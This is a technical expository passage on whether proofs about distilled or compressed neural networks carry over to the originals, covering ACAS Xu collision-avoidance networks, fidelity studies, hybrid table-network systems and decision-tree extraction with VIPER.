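A distilled student can support a proof about its teacher if a tool has bounded the difference between them. In their 2022 paper, Xiang and Shao replaced ACAS Xu networks with students that had two hidden layers of ten neurons. They tried to prove that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For 18 of the 27 networks, the student and its bound proved this property for the original. The other nine remained undecided because the violations found on the students may not occur in the originals. Verifying the students was much faster than verifying the originals,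 though computing the bound also takes time.

### How closely students copy their teachers

Tests of ordinary students show why a tight bound over a large region is unlikely. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes generalization, which is how well the student does on new data, from fidelity, which is how closely it matches the teacher. One of the paper's measures of fidelity is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher predict the same class.

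On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, a student given enough training examples agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of the test images. The teacher was a small network of the same architecture, trained on 200 digits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the student and teacher were larger but again shared an architecture, and they agreed on less than 80% of the test images, even after the researchers enlarged the training set with synthetic images. With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best method reached 86% agreement.

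These figures rule out Top-1 equivalence on any region that contains an image the student and teacher classify differently. Some of their agreement would also occur without copying, because two accurate classifiers agree wherever both are right. Stanton and colleagues found that students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

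A student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent the teacher exactly, since it could have the same weights. The researchers therefore looked to the training for the cause of the disagreement between them. More varied training data slightly improved agreement on the test images but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training data itself. In a simplified experiment with a small network, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on only 83% after 5,000.

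Agreement came close to 100% only when the student started near the solution. Stanton and colleagues initialized the student with a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to a quarter of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student converged to a different and worse solution. With 37.5%, it converged to nearly the same function as the teacher. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no measurable difference. A student that starts so close to the teacher would probably also suit lock-step analysis, but it offers no savings because it has to be the same size as the teacher.

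*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later found the same gap, with fidelity always short of 100% when teacher and student had the same architecture. On small data sets, students with higher fidelity did gain more from distillation, so copying the teacher seems to help there.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured a student language model's fidelity by how similar its text was to its teacher's in wording and meaning. Distillation made students more similar to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the correlation between similarity and the student's performance on mathematical reasoning and instruction following was weak and not statistically significant. A student's good test score is therefore poor evidence that it behaves like its teacher. Similar wording is weak evidence too, since two answers with opposite meanings can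 differ by a single word such as "not".

The same caution applies to refusals of harmful requests. If the training data contain no harmful requests, the objective does not reward the student for copying the teacher's refusals, although the student may learn them indirectly. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, pruned language models lost much of their refusal behaviour when the retraining data had no safety examples. The effect may differ in size for distilled models, but a developer has good reason to test a student's refusals directly.

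### A collision-avoidance table turned into 45 networks

The ACAS Xu networks, on which researchers have tested most of the verification tools described so far, are also students, and their teacher was a lookup table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million combinations, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system looks up the nearest combination and gives the advisory with the highest score.

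The table's 600 million scores take up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table. They cared more about the order of the scores than their exact values, so their training penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's.

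The network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of the table's states, or about 2.4 million states. They differed more often where the advice matters most. When the table advised a particular turn, the network gave the same advisory in 90% to 94% of the states.

The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The version now used as the standard test for verifiers has 50 neurons per layer, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

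In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.85 in 10,000 with the first set of small networks. After two changes to the training, the networks' probability fell to 1.45. In one encounter, the network avoided a near collision by turning the aircraft in a different direction than the table did. Julian and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's smooth interpolation between the table's entries. A student can outperform its teacher only where the two differ, so this improvement is also evidence against treating them as the same system.

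Suppose a verifier proves that one of the networks always commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The table may still contain a "clear of conflict" entry for such a state, because training tolerates errors and may have smoothed that entry over. Conversely, a property of the table's advice doesn't have to hold for the networks, which give different advice in some of the same states and compute their own values between the table's entries.

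The usual motive for verifying a smaller version is also absent here, because compressing the table into a network reduced the memory needed but made the proof harder. The table returns the same advisory for every input nearest to a given entry, so a program can check a property of its advice by going through the entries in the region the property covers. This is a large but routine computation over at most 120 million entries. Checking the network requires reasoning about infinitely many inputs.

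### Collisions despite proofs about single outputs

Even for the networks themselves, proofs about single outputs don't show that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the whole control loop, in which the network gives advice every second and the aircraft moves in response. They made the favorable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

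Their method changes the system slightly so that they can check it by running the networks:

1. Round the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network. On any one grid cell, the network then gives a single advisory.
2. Start with every possible collision and compute which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. Run the network on the grid cells that cover those states, and keep only the ones where its advice actually leads to the collision.
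4. Repeat, going back one second at a time, until no states are left or the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active.

If the search runs out of predecessors for every collision, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a starting point, the researchers simulate that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If that simulation has no collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

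Over the full range of speeds, the search usually took no more than a minute to find an encounter that also ended in a collision when the original networks were used. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system commanded a turn that took it back. In another, the aircraft was slow, and the other one came into range too fast for it to get out of the way.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. When both aircraft were at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. Over 150 million encounters, no collision involved an aircraft whose own speed exceeded 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

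Bak and Tran's results don't show whether the table would have caused the same collisions. The collision with the fast intruder may well be inherited from the table, since it seems to come from the limited range at which the system becomes active. The turn back into the other aircraft's path could be an error of the networks or of the table. Simulating the same encounters with the table would help answer this, but their analysis covers only the networks.

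Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system never causes a collision if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. They warn that safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original. But if a manufacturer built the rounding step into the system, the proof would apply directly to the networks as installed.

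### Keeping the table where the networks may disagree

If the table is the accepted standard, one could instead prove where the networks agree with it and use the table everywhere else. The hybrid system in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* does this. It divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network can give only advisories that the table also gives there. The system uses the network where the proof succeeds and stores the table's entries for the other boxes. During flight, a check module returns the table's advice if the current input lies in a stored box.

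Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's run-time check is similar in principle, but it uses the network's confidence, while the hybrid stores a list of boxes. The hybrid saves memory only if the list is short, so a network that agrees with the table in more places makes the whole system smaller.

For the tests, the designers fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that both aircraft were at the same height, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, the fast but incomplete verifier, processed them in about 15 minutes. Complete verifiers then needed 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network, for the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle.

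*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which extends the method, summarises that earlier study's results. Networks of two shapes agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, and the stored parts of the table took up 162 kB and 39 kB respectively. The networks took up most of the memory. At 95% agreement and without a fallback, the system would have given different advice from the table in about one case in twenty.

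The guarantee is slightly weaker than exact agreement. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so a network that passes the check gives the same one throughout the box. In the others, the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them at any point in the box. If one corner has "weak left" and its neighbour "strong left", the network may switch between them at a different place than the table does. A proof about the table's advice holds for the hybrid only if it also allows for the advisories of the neighbouring entries. A proof that covers a whole flight must allow for them at every step, because a slightly different turn leads to a different next state.

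The proof also covers only the two fixed speeds. The designers argue that these are mostly the worst case, because the table gives similar advice when an aircraft flies more slowly. That argument is about typical behaviour, so the other boxes still need to be checked. Bak and Tran found collisions at a wide range of speeds. The hybrid also inherits the faults of the table, which itself had near collisions in simulation.

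Another option is to compress the table into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests that leads to a stored value. If it represents the table exactly, which is possible, a proof about either one holds for the other.

### Replacing a network with a decision tree

Distillation can also go in the opposite direction, from a neural network to something simpler. VIPER, the algorithm in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), starts with a network that controls some system, such as a robot or a player in a game. It produces a decision tree, which compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold until it arrives at an action. *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts the method to several interacting agents, describes the training as a series of rounds:

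1. Let the tree from the previous round control the system and record the states it passes through. In the first round, the original network controls it.
2. For each recorded state, look up the action that the network would take, and add the pair to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from these data, with a higher chance for states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on that set.

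At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

Step 1 follows the tree because a tree that makes one mistake may end up in states that the network never visits. If the training data contained only states the network visits, the tree would not learn how to recover. The weight in step 3 is the value of the state under the network's policy minus the value of the worst available action. If the state is worth 10 points and the worst action 2, the weight is 8. If every action is worth 10, the weight is 0, because it doesn't matter what the tree does there.

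The difference in expected cost between the tree and the network equals the number of steps times the average loss that VIPER is designed to reduce. A small loss therefore means that the tree performs about as well as the network on average, but the tree may still take a different action in some states.

Suppose that a car's controller uses the example network N, where x from 0 to 1 measures how close an obstacle is, and brakes whenever N(x) is above 1.2, which happens when x is above 0.95. A tree distilled from it might have a single test, which brakes if x is above 0.93 and otherwise continues. The property to prove is that the car brakes whenever x is above 0.94. Each end point of a tree covers a box of inputs, so a verifier only has to check that every box containing such an x leads to braking. In this tree, the only such box is the one with x above 0.93, and it leads to braking.

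If the tree controls the car, the proof is valid because it is about the function that will run. The tree doesn't have to match the network closely. A bad network would probably produce a bad tree, but anything proved about the tree would still be true. As with Guidotti and colleagues' pruned networks, the developer only has to accept the smaller system's performance. A proof about the car's whole trajectory also needs a correct model of how the car moves.

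Suppose the network performs slightly better in tests, so the developer installs it and cites the proof about the tree. At x = 0.945 the network doesn't brake, so the property is false for the network. The two controllers disagree on only 2% of the range, and the tests may not have covered those inputs or may have scored the difference as harmless.

The developer lacks a proof that the tree and the network take the same action throughout the region. The tree takes a single action in each of its boxes, so a verifier could check the network one box at a time, as the hybrid collision-avoidance system does with the boxes of its table. In the example, this check would fail for the box above 0.93.
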